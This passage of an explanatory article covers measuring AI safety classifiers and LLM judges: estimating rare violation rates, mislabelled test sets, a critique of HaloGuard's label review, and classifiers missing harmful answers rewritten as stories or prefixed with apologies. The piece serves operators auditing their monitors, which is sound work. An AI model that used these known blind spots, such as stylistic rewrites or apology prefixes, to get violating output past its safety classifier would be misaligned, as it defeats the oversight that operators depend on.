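which is more than six times the truth. If the rate had instead fallen to 0.8%, the formula would give −0.12%, which is impossible. An error in recall does much less damage. If the true recall were 70% instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.08%.

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and similarly warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

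Measuring the false positive rate more precisely helps, but slowly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here it is approximately

[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²,

where n is the number of answers the classifier scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled compliant and violating examples used to measure f and r. For a judge that approves 30% of answers, Lee and colleagues find that about 200 labelled examples give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They also recommend a small pilot to find out which class needs more labels.

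When violations are rare, almost all the uncertainty comes from the middle term. With 1,000 compliant examples and a very large n, the margin of error is about ±0.7 percentage points, seven times the violation rate. Reducing it to ±0.05 points would take about 190,000 compliant examples. An operator willing to label that many random answers could count the violations directly, without the formula.

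Checking the flagged answers by hand is usually better. In the example, a reviewer who checks all 1,089 finds 90 real violations. Dividing by the recall gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 violations in 100,000 answers, without using the false positive rate. An error in the recall still affects the estimate, but only in proportion. If the true recall is 60% rather than 90%, the estimate is two thirds of the real number. The corrected rate is more useful for common events, such as how often the chatbot suggests seeing a clinician.

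Comparing two versions of a chatbot is even riskier, because the classifier may judge one version's answers better than the other's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers changes, if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is actually right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when that condition fails. Two large models judged two smaller models' answers to biology questions. For one of the judges, r − f was 0.53 on one smaller model's answers and only 0.18 on the other's. A corrected comparison that used the same error rates for both smaller models favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

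An operator could make this mistake without noticing. A new version of the medical chatbot might explain packets more often, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. The corrected violation rate would then seem to rise from 0.1% to 0.66%, even though the new version gives no more personal doses than the old one. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting r − f separately for each model.

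### When the test labels are wrong

Rare violations make labels unreliable in a test set too. Suppose someone labels 10,000 random answers, correctly marking all 10 violations but also wrongly marking 0.5% of the compliant answers as violating. The test set then has about 60 answers labelled as violations. A perfect classifier flags only the 10 real ones, so its measured recall is about 17%. A second person should therefore check every answer the first marked as violating, which here means reading only about 60.

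A second opinion helps less where experts disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's responses about mental health were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier that scored 90% against one clinician's labels would probably have learned that clinician's habits.

Wrong labels can also make a good classifier look worse than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 cases in which one of its classifiers for users' prompts disagreed with the labels of English-language benchmarks. Checking each prompt against HaloGuard's own written policy showed that the classifier was wrong in 648 cases and the benchmark label was wrong in 731, while 41 were too ambiguous to settle.

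The developers attributed 77% of the apparent misses, but only 3% of the false alarms, to wrong benchmark labels. The prompts that benchmarks had labelled harmful included "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for a plan for world domination. After the developers corrected the labels they considered wrong, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its F1 rose from 90.9% to 95.3%.

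The examples are convincing, and the developers offer a plausible explanation, that annotators tend to label doubtful prompts as harmful. But the corrected scores are less reliable than they seem.

The reviewers checked only the cases where HaloGuard disagreed with the benchmark's label. If HaloGuard passes the request for a joke about men, they see the case and count it as correct. If it flags the request, its answer matches the benchmark's label and nobody checks it, although it is a false alarm under HaloGuard's policy. This kind of review can raise the classifier's score but never lower it. The developers call the corrected figures "a conservative lower bound" because they didn't review every failure and left the ambiguous ones as errors. That would be right only if none of the unreviewed cases were mistakes that had been scored as correct.

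HaloGuard's policy was also the standard for deciding which labels were wrong. This is a reasonable way to test whether the classifier follows that policy, but it doesn't prove that the benchmarks mislabelled the prompts under their own policies. It also makes the corrected 95.3% useless for ranking HaloGuard against other classifiers, because nobody reviewed their failures and they presumably lost points on the same doubtful labels. The uncorrected scores still give the fair comparison.

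HaloGuard's developers don't name the reviewers. People who built a classifier know what they meant it to do, and can usually find a reason why a doubtful verdict was right. In an outside check, independent reviewers would judge a mixed set of prompts against the policy, including some on which the classifier and the benchmark agreed, without seeing either one's label. The HaloGuard report gives the smaller model's false positive rate on English prompts as 4.3% in the text but 22.1% in a table of results by language, and an outside check might also settle which figure to believe.

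### Does style change the verdict?

A classifier can do well on one chatbot's answers and worse on the same content written in another style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open classifiers on 100 model responses, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each response as bullet points, as a news report and as a story, while keeping its meaning. New human labels matched the original labels for at least 99% of the rewritten texts. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses that each classifier missed.

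| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

With 50 harmful responses, each text accounts for 2 percentage points, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five texts. The HarmBench classifier's misses tripled from 6 to 18, which is hard to attribute to chance. LlamaGuard3 missed no more harmful stories than harmful originals, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. An operator could repeat the experiment with little work by rewriting the violations in its own test set in several styles and checking by hand that each version still contains the forbidden dose.

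Apologies may be a more serious problem with chatbots, which apologise often. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 general language models to judge which of two responses was safer. In one test the two were identical except that one began with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. The right answer was a tie, but most judges favoured the one with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Rewording a response at greater length had less effect, and several judges slightly preferred the shorter version.

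When the judges compared responses from two different models, which is closer to real use, adding the apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. These judges are old general-purpose models that compared pairs, so the figures don't carry over to a small classifier that scores one answer at a time. But high agreement with human labels on a test set can still be misleading for such a classifier. If most of the compliant examples contain an apology, a classifier that has learned only to recognise apologies will agree closely with the labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed best with people were not necessarily the least affected by such phrases.

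The test for the medical chatbot's classifier is to add "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice, but" to the start of violating answers. The answers still give the dose, so their scores should hardly change.

### Unfamiliar content

Developers can see how a classifier handles new kinds of violation by leaving a topic out of training and then testing on it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did this with four risk topics in a collection of user prompts. Performance held up on three of them, but accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. A request for the full text of a novel doesn't sound dangerous, so learning to spot dangerous-sounding requests on other topics doesn't help a classifier catch it. The ban on personal doses is more like copyright than violence in this respect, because requests that break it can also sound harmless.

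How much a good score on an unfamiliar benchmark tells you depends on what the benchmark tests. Li and colleagues report that LPG, their policy-reading classifier, reached an F1 of 96.4% on HarmBench, which was not in its training data, compared with an average of 77.9% on the benchmarks it had trained for. HarmBench is built from plainly harmful requests, so LPG could score well on it and still often ignore what a rule said, as the outside audit found.

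Classifiers also tend to do best on tests built by their own developers. The classifier in *AdaGuard* lists every rule that a text breaks. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat all the other locally run models on the project's own test set. But on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers created, it scored 76.8%, behind DynaGuard-8B at 80.1%. Neither result shows which classifier would work better for a third party.

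*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most negative result. Several safety classifiers did little better than chance on outputs unlike those used to validate them. However, people labelled only outputs that another classifier had already flagged, so the test left out the easy compliant cases.

Even a sound test result goes out of date. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes how a deployed classifier's verdicts get worse as users' habits shift. It proposes continually estimating how well the verdicts match the operator's policy, and retraining only when easier repairs fail. A simple version is to label a few hundred fresh answers every month and whenever the chatbot's model changes.

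The operator should keep a fixed set of old labelled answers and run the classifier on it at every check. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day because a vendor had upgraded the model that did the judging. The team spent a long time confirming that the tools being judged had not got worse. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set would have revealed the change within minutes. A small classifier on the operator's own hardware doesn't change unless someone replaces it, so if its flag rate jumps while its verdicts on the old answers stay the same, the chatbot or its users must have changed.
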